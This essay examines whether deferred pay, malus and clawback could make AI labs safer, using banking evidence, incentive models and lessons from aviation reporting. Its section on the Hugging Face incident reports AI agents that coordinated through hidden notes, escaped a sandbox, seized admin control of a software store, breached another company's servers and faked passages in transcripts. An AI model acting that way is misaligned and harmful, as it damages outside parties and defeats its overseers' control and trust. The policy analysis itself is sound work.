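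In 2010 the UK introduced its Remuneration Code, which made banks defer part of their bonuses for at least three years. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the Code. Systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one company spreads through the financial system, rose in both groups after 2010 but rose less at the banks, as the regulators had hoped. An earlier version of the study covered 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies. Investors also seemed to like the Code. Shares in the affected firms rose 5% in the three days around its announcement, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016).

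The Code arrived while governments around the world were tightening capital rules, which make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. The tighter rules alone could have made UK banks safer than ordinary UK companies. De Angelis and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears when UK banks are compared with banks in the EU or the US. The Code may have helped, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from everything else that happened to banks in those years.

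Kleymenova and Tuna also found that more chief executives left UK banks without being forced out. A bank can usually find another experienced banker, but a lab might have more trouble replacing its leading safety researcher if she left for a rival with easier pay terms, and the rival would gain her knowledge.

The EU's limit on bonuses did worse. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found no evidence that banks whose executives were more affected by the limit became less risky, and several of their results pointed to higher risk. Executive turnover rose, mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks. The banks kept most of their other executives by raising fixed pay. A bank with higher fixed pay has less room to cut spending when it loses money, because it can reduce bonuses but has to keep paying salaries.

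A lab that moved all its staff from equity to cash would face the same difficulty during a pause, because revenue might fall while the wage bill would not. If it moved only 50 evaluators, the amount would be too small to matter.

These results are also open to doubt. The limit barely affected most EU banks outside the UK, because their bonuses were already below it. The euro area was still recovering from its debt crisis, and US banks, the comparison group, had new rules of their own.

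### The UK's decision to remove the limit

The UK scrapped its bonus limit in October 2023. This gave economists a better test, because UK banks had relied heavily on bonuses before the limit existed. De Angelis and colleagues followed UK and EU banks through 2025. Neither the price of insuring a bank's debt against default nor measures of extreme losses rose significantly in the UK compared with the EU, though there was weak evidence that the insurance price rose from early 2025. But UK banks began to borrow more, and their shares became 15 to 22% more sensitive to movements in the whole market.

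Managers who hold options have a reason to prefer this kind of risk, because they can offset a market-wide fall with their own investments but can't easily protect themselves from a disaster at their own bank. A comparable shift at an AI lab would not show up in its share price. For example, a launch that made a biological attack slightly more likely might not change how Anthropic's shares move with the market.

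The effect on pay was much clearer.

| Change for top managers at UK banks, compared with EU banks | |
|---|---|
| Variable pay | +32.1% |
| Fixed pay | −15.4% |
| Total pay | +18.7% |

Shareholders did not visibly benefit, as UK banks' share prices did not improve relative to EU banks' and their return on equity fell. De Angelis and colleagues think the limit had kept banks from bidding up pay for talented bankers, and that they started again when it was removed. At the banks that had paid the largest bonuses in 2013, before the limit existed, the ratio of variable to fixed pay rose nearly twice as much as at the others, which suggests that their habits had survived almost ten years under the rule.

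The sample included only six listed UK banks, and the first announcement came during a political and financial crisis in September 2022. Still, the finding about competition is relevant to labs that have been outbidding each other with share awards. A limit that applied to all of them might save their shareholders money even if it did little for safety. The finding about habits suggests that a temporary pay policy at a lab would have little effect after it ended.

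This study doesn't cover the UK's shorter deferral periods, which came two years later. Bad outcomes can take four years or more to surface, so a proper evaluation probably won't be possible until about 2030. Meanwhile, the advice governments receive is fairly modest. In an expert opinion for the Swiss government, Ruigrok recommended longer deferral, no limit on bonuses, and clawback, but warned against overstating the benefits of clawback.

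### An experiment with loan officers

Studies of whole banks can't easily show whether pay changes an individual's everyday decisions. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper tested this directly in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015). They recruited more than 200 loan officers from Indian banks and asked them to decide which loans to approve, using real applications from a lender's files. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid but didn't tell the officers.

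In an experiment, researchers paid some loan officers a fee for every loan they approved, whether or not the borrower had repaid. Other officers earned money for approving good loans and lost money for approving bad ones. This second group examined the files more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. The benefit was smaller when the researchers paid the officers three months later or limited how much an officer could lose.

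The delay in this experiment only made the reward feel more distant. It had no benefit, because the researchers knew from the start which loans had gone bad. A lab could therefore pay bonuses quickly for work it can check quickly. For example, an evaluator who finds the flaws that colleagues have planted in a test model could receive her bonus the same week. The lab would keep long deferral for launch decisions, whose results it can't know for years.

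Pay also changed what the officers believed. Those who earned a fee for each approval rated the same loans as less risky than officers who lost money on bad ones. Linda Babcock's lawsuit experiment found a similar bias, but the loan officers were experienced professionals reviewing the kind of file they saw every day, and little money was at stake. So an evaluator with $6 million of equity can't rely on her expertise to keep her judgement unbiased.

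A loan officer learns within a year or two whether her judgement was sound, and her bank can use thousands of past loans to correct her. But an evaluator at an AI lab may spend her whole career without finding out whether a model she approved could have caused a catastrophe.

### What companies did when they adopted clawback

Many companies adopted clawback policies voluntarily before US exchanges made them compulsory in 2023. Most of these policies let the board recover bonuses if the company restated its accounts. Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin (2013) found that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting such a policy, and that investors appeared to trust their reported profits more.

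Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) looked at what else the companies had changed. Suppose a manager needs another $10 million of profit to reach her bonus target. She could raise reported profit by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. If that assumption proves unreasonable, the company may have to restate its accounts and she may lose the bonus. Or she could cut $10 million from research, which also harms the company but leaves the accounts accurate, so there is no reason to restate them.

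Chan and colleagues found that companies with clawback manipulated their earnings less through accounting choices and more by changing how they ran the business, so total manipulation did not fall. At those under strong pressure to meet short-term targets, profits and share prices improved for a while and then fell back.

Fewer restatements may not mean fewer errors. In an experiment published in 2015, Jonathan Pyzoha found that when a clawback policy was in force, financial executives with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to accept an auditor's proposed restatement. The clawback gave them a reason to defend the original accounts. They were more likely to agree when the auditor was respected.

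Both problems would probably be worse at a lab. Companies have detailed accounting rules, outside auditors with legal duties, and shareholders who can sue, yet managers still avoided the trigger. If a lab cancelled deferred pay whenever staff released a model that had failed a required test, staff could test less rigorously so that fewer models failed, or let hundreds of the lab's own engineers use a model before running the test required for public release. An executive whose pay was at stake would also have reason to dispute an evaluator's finding. Pyzoha's result about auditors is more encouraging, since a strong outside evaluator might make the finding harder to dispute.

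### Why compulsory deferral can reduce care

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, explains why a very long deferral of pay may not be best, even if an employer always learns more by waiting longer. In the paper's model, shareholders don't bear the full cost of a bank's failure, so they want the manager to take less care than would be best for society. A regulator can't see how careful the manager is, but can require the bank to delay her pay.

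In a simplified example, a manager can save effort by skipping some checks, which raises the chance of a serious failure by 20 percentage points. The bank promises her $1 million if no failure has surfaced by the payment date. She values money a year away at 10% less than money now. Half of all failures surface within three years, 70% within four, 80% within seven and 85% within ten.

| Years she waits | What the bonus is worth to her today | Extra chance of losing it if she skips the checks | What skipping the checks costs her |
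|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $729,000 | 10% | $73,000 |
| 4 | $656,000 | 14% | $92,000 |
| 7 | $478,000 | 16% | $77,000 |
| 10 | $349,000 | 17% | $59,000 |

Waiting a fourth year makes her more careful because many failures surface in that year. After that, little new information arrives, and the bonus keeps losing value to her. With a ten-year wait, the bank would have to promise about $1.55 million to give her as much reason to be careful as she had with a four-year wait. Shareholders who expect someone else to pay for most of a failure may prefer to save the money and accept less care. Hoffmann and his co-authors conclude that very strict deferral rules always reduce care in this way.

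In the model, moderate rules on delaying pay reliably help only when the manager could earn a lot elsewhere. The bank has to pay her generously however careful it wants her to be, and without a rule it might pay most of the money at once. If a rule makes the bank hold the money for four years, it can pay her only if no failure occurs, at little extra cost. A bank pays a manager with poor alternatives only what it takes to make her careful, and it has already chosen the cheapest delay for doing so. A compulsory delay may then lead the bank to ask for more care or less, depending on how quickly failures surface.

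Leading AI researchers have excellent job options elsewhere, so a moderate deferral rule should suit labs well. But what counts as moderate depends on how fast failures surface, which nobody knows for AI. If only a fifth of serious problems surfaced within four years and three-fifths within seven, skipping the checks would cost the same manager $26,000 under a four-year deferral and $57,000 under a seven-year one. That would support the deferral of five to seven years suggested earlier for labs. If most serious problems instead surface within months of a launch, seven years is too long.

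Rules about managers' pay also have less effect when somebody else makes the decision. *Bank Regulation, CEO Compensation, and Boards* (Kolm, Laux and Lóránth, 2017) concludes that such rules are very effective if the board leaves the choice of strategy to the chief executive. They work less well if the board helps choose the strategy, because it answers to shareholders and the rules don't change its own incentives. At Anthropic, deferring an executive's pay would achieve little if the pressure to launch came from founders with $20 billion each in ordinary shares.

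### Paying for vigilance or for discoveries

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) makes a similar comparison in a model of AI regulation. A government requires AI companies to hire private regulators, and the paper compares two ways of paying those regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator earns money only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. Under "vigilant incentives", which work much like malus, every regulator receives a payment but loses it if the government later discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed.

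Suppose being thorough costs a regulator an extra $1 million, the payment is $1.2 million, and a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time while a lax one never does. These are the proportions in the paper's main example. A regulator's profit then depends on how companies behave.

| Regulator's profit, in $ million | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Withdrawable payment, thorough | Withdrawable payment, lax |
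|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are careful only when the regulator is thorough | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Companies are always careful | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Companies are always reckless | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first row matters most. When companies can see that a regulator is thorough, they behave safely, so the regulator finds nothing and earns no bounty. It then stops being thorough, and the companies become reckless again. The withdrawable payment rewards a thorough regulator for preventing unsafe behaviour. In simulations of 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied whoever was doing best, bounties made almost no difference, while withdrawable payments led many regulators to become thorough and made companies safer.

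The withdrawable payment also has weaknesses. In the second row, a lax regulator does best because there is nothing for it to miss, so regulators grow complacent when companies have behaved well for a long time. In the third row, even a thorough regulator misses too much to cover its costs. The model squares the 60%, as if the regulator had to catch two companies to keep the payment. A larger payment would help, but it would also slow companies down when the risk was acceptably small.

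Bova and colleagues wrote about firms that regulate other firms, but a risk evaluator is an employee with a salary, a manager and probably a conscience. The first row still describes the evaluator's situation fairly well. Engineers at a lab know how hard their evaluators look, and may fix flaws in advance if they expect a serious test. A bonus for each flaw found would then pay the best evaluators least, because they would have fewer flaws left to find. This strengthens the case against such bonuses for regular testers, though a bounty may still make sense for an engineer who happens to notice a danger.

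The case for withdrawing an evaluator's pay is weaker, because in the model the government has its own way of discovering what a regulator missed. At a lab, a missed flaw may be discovered only through an accident, or never. Planting flaws would partly solve this, since an evaluator who had become complacent would miss them even if the AI system itself was safe. The model also leaves out false alarms, which withdrawing pay would encourage in the same way as harm-linked notes.

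## Can a safety failure be defined and judged fairly?

Malus, clawback and harm-linked notes work only if someone can establish that a safety failure has happened. The lab has to choose what triggers them, and that choice largely determines who loses pay.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What the lab must prove | Who could dispute it | How staff could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A model caused a defined loss | Anyone with pay at stake, by blaming the user or another company | Set the threshold very high |
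| Breach of the safety framework | The framework required a step that staff did not take | Whoever interprets the framework | Write vague rules, or change them |
| Finding by a regulator or auditor | An outside body reached a formal finding | The lab, by appealing or settling | Narrow what the auditor may examine |
| Concealment or misreporting | A person knew something important and hid or misstated it | The person accused | Avoid looking, or avoid writing things down |
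| No fault | A defined event happened, and the person belonged to a listed group | Members of the group, but only over the definition | Classify the event as something milder |

Harm depends partly on luck. Suppose ten teams run tests with equally weak security, and a model escapes from only one of them. If pay is cut only when harm occurs, that team alone loses pay, although the other nine were just as careless.

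An outside finding of a safety failure is more credible than the lab's own, but it may take years, and companies often settle without admitting fault. The terms of an award should therefore specify whether a settlement counts as a safety failure.

Concealment is the fairest ground for taking money from an individual, because she can always avoid the penalty by telling the truth. But it is hard to prove what somebody knew, and a penalty for concealment doesn't cover an executive who deliberately avoided finding out.

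The no-fault rule comes from accounting. Suppose a listed US company pays an executive a $1 million bonus, then corrects its reported profits, and the corrected profits would have earned her only $700,000. She has to return the extra $300,000 even if she had nothing to do with the error. A safety failure doesn't produce a corrected figure for calculating the repayment, so a lab would have to decide in advance how much executives would lose, perhaps 20% of the year's deferred pay for each of the ten most senior.

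### How three banks decided

In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's London office, including Bruno Iksil, whom the press called the "London Whale", lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The bank disclosed the losses in May and by July had moved to take back about two years' pay from each of Iksil and his two London managers. The head of their division, Ina Drew, voluntarily gave up a similar amount. The following January the board cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million.

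Wells Fargo moved much more slowly. Branch staff under heavy sales pressure had opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in December 2013, but the chief executive, John Stumpf, lost no pay over it until September 2016, a week after senators attacked him at a hearing. He then gave up $41 million in unvested shares. The bank took back another $28 million from him in April 2017, after an investigation for the independent directors found that he had been too slow to act on warnings. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, lost about $67 million. Before either executive lost any pay, the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people, most of them in junior jobs.

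Goldman Sachs took longer still. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2020), the bank arranged three bond sales in 2012 and 2013 that raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment company, and some Goldman bankers took part in a scheme to defraud 1MDB. Goldman's board announced its pay cuts in October 2020, on the day the bank settled with the US and other governments. Goldman Sachs (2020) put the cuts at $174 million, with $76 million coming from three bankers implicated in the scheme, $67 million from five former senior executives and $31 million from four current ones.

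| | JPMorgan | Wells Fargo | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost | More than $100 million | More than $180 million | About $174 million |
| Who decided | Managers, and the board for the chief executive | Independent directors | The board |
| Time to the first announced cuts for senior staff | Two months after the bank disclosed the losses | Almost three years after the first press report | About eight years after the first bond sale |
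| Who lost pay | A trader and the managers above him, up to the chief executive | Senior executives and managers | Three implicated bankers and nine past or present executives |

JPMorgan could act quickly because its losses were recent and quantified. An AI lab would seldom have that advantage. At Goldman, the delay also made the money harder to recover. The bank still held only $24 million of the $76 million it wanted from the three implicated bankers, and had to pursue the other $52 million. *$174 Million Quasi-Clawback* (Jokela, 2020) notes that the board had added a forfeiture term to its 2018 year-end share awards, around the time the matter emerged.

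Goldman's pay cuts for its other executives worked much like a no-fault rule. The board said that no past or current senior manager had known of the crimes when the bank arranged the bonds, and called the affair an "institutional failure". The chief executive, David Solomon, helped run the investment bank in those years, but nobody accused him of wrongdoing. Banking Dive reports that the penalty cut his 2020 pay by $10 million, or 36%, to $17.5 million. Without the penalty, according to Fortune (2021), he would have earned roughly the same as in 2019. The same board set both his pay and the penalty, so it could have raised his pay to offset the penalty without saying so. A cut to deferred pay from earlier years is harder to disguise because the amount is already on record.

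### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to limit what a model can reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) began leaving one another notes in a shared software store. Around 26 May some of them got onto the internet, and an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

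On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders shut the store down and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

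METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, sent three researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI is publicly known to have lost pay over the attack.

Under a harm trigger, the result would have depended on the threshold. At $1 billion in damage, the figure in California's SB 53, probably nobody would have lost any pay. If any break-in at another company had been enough to trigger it, the lab would still have had to decide whose failure it was. The on-call staff would have been the easiest to blame, because their advice is on record.

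A framework trigger would have needed proof that OpenAI had broken its own rules. Wijk and colleagues didn't settle whether it had, because their task was to study how the agents had behaved, not how OpenAI handled its investigation or planned to prevent a repeat.

No public finding by a regulator would have set off the third trigger. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of test. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which California's governor vetoed, would have covered the incident.

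On the known facts, a concealment trigger would not have applied to anyone either. The leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know how significant the message board was, so the team that saw the notes in May may have failed to pass the news on, which is different from hiding it. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had successfully faked passages. An evaluator could therefore report a false result in good faith, so the lab should have to show that she knew it was false.

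A no-fault rule for senior executives would have given the fairest result. They decided how much to spend on safeguards, and OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring more on its internal coding tools than on research tests. A modest pay cut for the people who set such priorities seems fair, even though none of them intended or foresaw the attack.

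Punishing the on-call staff would have been much less just. OpenAI says it still has to clarify who may pause or end a test. It has also adopted a new rule that on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The staff apparently had no such rule in June, but someone who ignored it next year could fairly be held accountable.

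### When a lab can rewrite its own rules

A lab's published safety framework could serve as a ready-made standard for pay, but the lab can change it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose an Anthropic executive had held $1 million of deferred pay, which she would lose if she broke the framework. She would have lost the money if she had continued to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards in January, but kept it if she had done so in March, when a rival was close behind. The risk to the public would have been the same in both months. Executives who help to write the framework could therefore protect their own pay by weakening it, even if they believed the change was right for other reasons.

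The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. In many of the frameworks, companies said only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, and left unclear who had the final say. Companies also revised their frameworks without listing or justifying the changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the frameworks had become stronger or weaker.

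Vague wording in a safety commitment can protect staff almost as well as rewriting the commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said this model couldn't, but admitted it had no definitive way to test for that.

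OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant, but it relied partly on the judgement of its own Safety Advisory Group. If members of that group could have lost deferred pay over a breach, they would have had a financial interest in how they ruled.

A lab could fix part of this by tying each award to the framework in force when it made the award. Anthropic's executive would then have stayed bound by the old pause rule until her 2025 award paid out. But some old rules turn out to be mistaken, and staff shouldn't lose money for following better ones. An independent panel could approve exceptions, provided the lab published its reasons. It would also help to base the trigger on a few precise rules, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, rather than on the framework's broad promises.

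### How penalties could hide near misses

A trigger that works in theory could still make a lab more dangerous if it discouraged staff from reporting problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

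The US aviation regulator asked pilots to report near misses, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator generally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it.

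An AI agent that escapes from a test without doing harm is a near miss, and OpenAI's staff saw one in May. Suppose a team leader with $1 million in deferred pay discovers such an escape. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab will blame her and cancel the whole sum if she reports it, and a 5% chance that someone will find out and she will lose it if she says nothing. Staying silent therefore saves her $150,000 on average. If the lab instead promises that nobody will lose pay over an honest mistake they report within ten days, reporting costs her nothing, while silence still costs her $50,000 on average.

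The promise has to cover her managers too. If executives lost pay every time someone reported an escape, they would have reason to discourage reports. A no-fault trigger should therefore apply only when outsiders suffer real harm, and the cut could be smaller if the lab found the problem first. OpenAI would not have qualified for the smaller cut in July, because Hugging Face detected the attack before it did.

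Reports are harder to anonymize at a lab than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps only ten people worked on a particular test. The lab would have to rely more on its promise not to punish people who report failures, and staff would judge that promise by how the lab treated the first few who came forward.

### Hindsight and scapegoats

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company accepted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But on 27 June the on-call staff were looking at a model behaving like a hacker during a hacking test. Anyone judging them now knows what happened two weeks later, which they didn't know at the time.

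Knowledge of the outcome is hard to set aside. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. Another group learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

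A lab could instead hide the outcome from some of the people who judge a case. It could show them the alert of 27 June exactly as the on-call staff saw it, mixed in with 20 alerts that came to nothing, and ask which ones justified stopping a test. If experienced responders rarely picked that alert, the lab shouldn't punish anyone for missing it. This would be harder with a famous case, but most lab failures never become widely known.

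Judging failures in hindsight does the most damage when the people blamed have little power. Iksil became the public face of JPMorgan's losses, and later said he had carried out a strategy his superiors had approved. US prosecutors never charged him. Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of junior staff for responding to sales targets that its executives had set. A simple safeguard would be a rule that no employee can lose a larger share of her deferred pay than the managers who approved her work, unless she deceived them.

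Labs can also find a scapegoat more easily when nobody is clearly responsible for a decision. After the incident, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks and moved the work into other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that a named team had previously been responsible for decisions on critical risks and could be held to account for them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had only made one change to its leadership, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. Whoever is right, a lab that wants to cut pay fairly should name the person responsible for each major test before the test begins.

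### Who should judge

A board committee would usually judge a safety failure fastest, and it already knows the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, oversees its safety practices on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But directors may avoid a finding that embarrasses them. At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that Fortune (2026) said could bring employees and executives millions or even billions of dollars. A ruling that senior executives had failed on safety could have put that money at risk.

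An outside panel would have less to lose, provided the lab couldn't control what the panel saw. The METR and Redwood investigation shows the difficulty. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They said that OpenAI was very forthcoming. They worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and admitted that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

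If staff could also lose pay because of an investigation like that, the lab would have even more reason to keep investigators out. A permanent panel would not need an invitation if every award gave it a right of access. The panel would also need more time. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

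The people who establish what went wrong should probably not also set the penalty. US law keeps the conclusions of air accident investigators out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that investigators can concentrate on safety. A lab could promise that nothing an employee tells its investigators will be used to cut her own pay unless she lies. The panel that sets the penalty would then have to rely on other evidence. Some people who deserved a penalty would escape it, but that seems acceptable in exchange for finding out how a dangerous model got out.

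An arbitrator is better suited to hearing appeals than to judging a complicated failure first, because she would see one person's case at a time and might miss how several people's decisions had combined. On appeal, she could check whether the panel had followed the terms of the award, however a court might later treat the result. She could also settle disputes over retaliation.

A regulator can demand documents and punish people the company would rather protect. The Federal Reserve banned Andrea Vella, one of the three Goldman bankers, from the industry, and another US regulator fined Stumpf $17.5 million. But the fine came in January 2020, more than three years after he left Wells Fargo, and no US agency yet has comparable power over the executives of AI labs. The panel should therefore make the first decision, and be able to reopen it if a regulator later finds something the panel missed.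 The panel could then cut only the pay that the lab still held, which is another reason to freeze vesting during an investigation.

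## Can forfeiture deter harms that are rare, delayed or catastrophic?

Even a fair panel will deter few people if they expect never to face it. The economist Gary Becker made the general point about crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated deterrence as a matter of how likely an offender is to be caught and how large the punishment is. The same approach gives a rough value for the threat of losing deferred pay:

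expected penalty = (chance of harm × chance of tracing it to her × sum at risk) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the yearly rate at which she discounts future money, and t is the number of years until she would feel the loss.

Suppose an executive would forfeit $3 million in deferred pay if the lab traced a serious harm to her decision. She can launch a model a month sooner by skipping a security check, which creates a 2% chance of such a harm. If the harm happens, the lab has a 20% chance of tracing it to her. Her expected loss is $12,000. If the loss is four years away and she discounts at 10% a year, it is equivalent to losing about $8,200 today, which an executive on a lab's pay could easily ignore.

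Now suppose the lab cancels the same $3 million whenever it finds that she skipped the check, whether or not harm follows, and it finds half of all such breaches. Her average loss is $1.5 million, or about $1.02 million after the same discount. That is 125 times as large as before, because the penalty no longer depends on a rare harm occurring and the lab tracing it to her.

Auditors may find fewer than half of all breaches. But if they examined only one launch in ten and caught 80% of the breaches in those, the threat would still be worth about $164,000, or 20 times as much as the penalty for harm.

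A lab could try to make up for a low chance of tracing by putting more money at risk. In the earlier example, reporting a flaw cost an employee $600,000. To outweigh the gain from not reporting it, the lab would have to put about $220 million at risk if it penalized the harm, but less than $1.8 million would be enough if it penalized the breach.

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the sum, but research on crime suggests that detection matters more. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the chance of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. The research firm NSI (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its size last. Some researchers think studies understate the effect of size because they test it separately from likelihood.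 The findings also may not apply to an executive planning a launch, whose position is very different from a burglar's. Still, a lab would probably do better to check often than to threaten an enormous penalty it will rarely impose.

### When the harm is larger than anyone can pay

Even punishment that is certain may be too weak to deter harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, since she can't lose more than she has. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million of assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

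If a launch could do $1 billion of harm, a safeguard that cuts the chance of that harm from 2% to 1% is worth $10 million to society on average. The table shows what the safeguard is worth to the executive with $3 million of deferred pay, if we ignore delay and assume that the lab always traces the harm to her.

| When she forfeits the $3 million | Average loss if she skips the safeguard | Average loss if she uses it | What using it saves her |
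|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever harm occurs | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| When harm occurs and she had skipped the safeguard | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| When the lab finds that she skipped it (half the time), with or without harm | $1.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million |

The top row works like strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, and the middle row works like negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless. Shavell found that limited wealth is less of a problem under negligence, because someone who takes proper care escapes liability. But the executive still pays nothing unless harm occurs. If the safeguard would delay the launch and cost her $100,000, only the rule in the bottom row gives her enough reason to use it.

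The largest labs may no longer be in this position themselves. In 2025 Trout wrote that most AI startups probably could not survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company, but that Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have survived by raising more money from investors. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. It might be able to pay for a $20 billion disaster, but an executive who helped to cause it could not.

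Forfeiture adds no incentive to prevent the most extreme harm, a catastrophe after which money has no use. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that some harms would bankrupt the company responsible or leave no working courts to enforce an award. If a model killed most of humanity, a careful executive's deferred pay would be as worthless as a reckless one's. Executives have much stronger reasons than pay to prevent this, including their own lives.

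### Harm that comes late

If the harm from a launch is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten years, a five-year deferral has a 50% chance of ending before the harm appears. Managers may also have left their posts by then. Trout cites research on industrial accidents which found that managers stay in their posts for only a few years, so companies struggle to hold anyone accountable for very rare disasters. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, a manager who serves for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before one happens.

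According to Trout, people also tend either to treat very small chances as zero or to exaggerate them greatly. The executive in the first example has a 0.4% chance of losing her pay (2% times 20%), and she may well treat that as zero.

Investment funds have a similar problem. A fund manager can earn steady profits by selling insurance against a market crash. If a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, she has a 77% chance of getting through five years without one, and she looks skilled until one happens. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* shows that postponed bonuses and clawback don't prevent strategies like this unless investors can also see what the manager is doing. A careless team at an AI lab can likewise go for years without an accident. The lab needs records of the tests each team ran and the security settings it used to tell careless teams from careful ones.

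### Staff who have sold or hedged

Malus can't recover money that an employee has already taken out, and the more other wealth she has, the less she fears forfeiture. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth matters equally to a person. On that assumption, losing $3 million hurts about ten times as much when she has $6 million as when she has $44 million, the average Anthropic holding.

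She could also insure herself. In the first example, a contract that repaid her if the lab cancelled her $3 million would cost only about $12,000 at a fair price. Or she could bet against the lab's shares, so that she made money from an incident. A ban on hedging should therefore apply to everyone with deferred pay, and should cover private insurance as well as share trades. Penalties for breaches are harder to insure against, because few insurers would cover someone who can decide whether to break the rule.

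### Harm with many causes

The 20% chance of tracing may be too high when the harm comes from a user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper, explains that a developer might blame a user who "jailbreaks" a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and argue that this breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. An executive could make the same argument to keep her pay.

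*Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that fault is hard to assign when many parties help to create a dangerous system that nobody fully understands. If an attacker had used models from three labs, and investigators were a third as likely to trace the harm to one executive, the $8,200 threat would fall to about $2,700.

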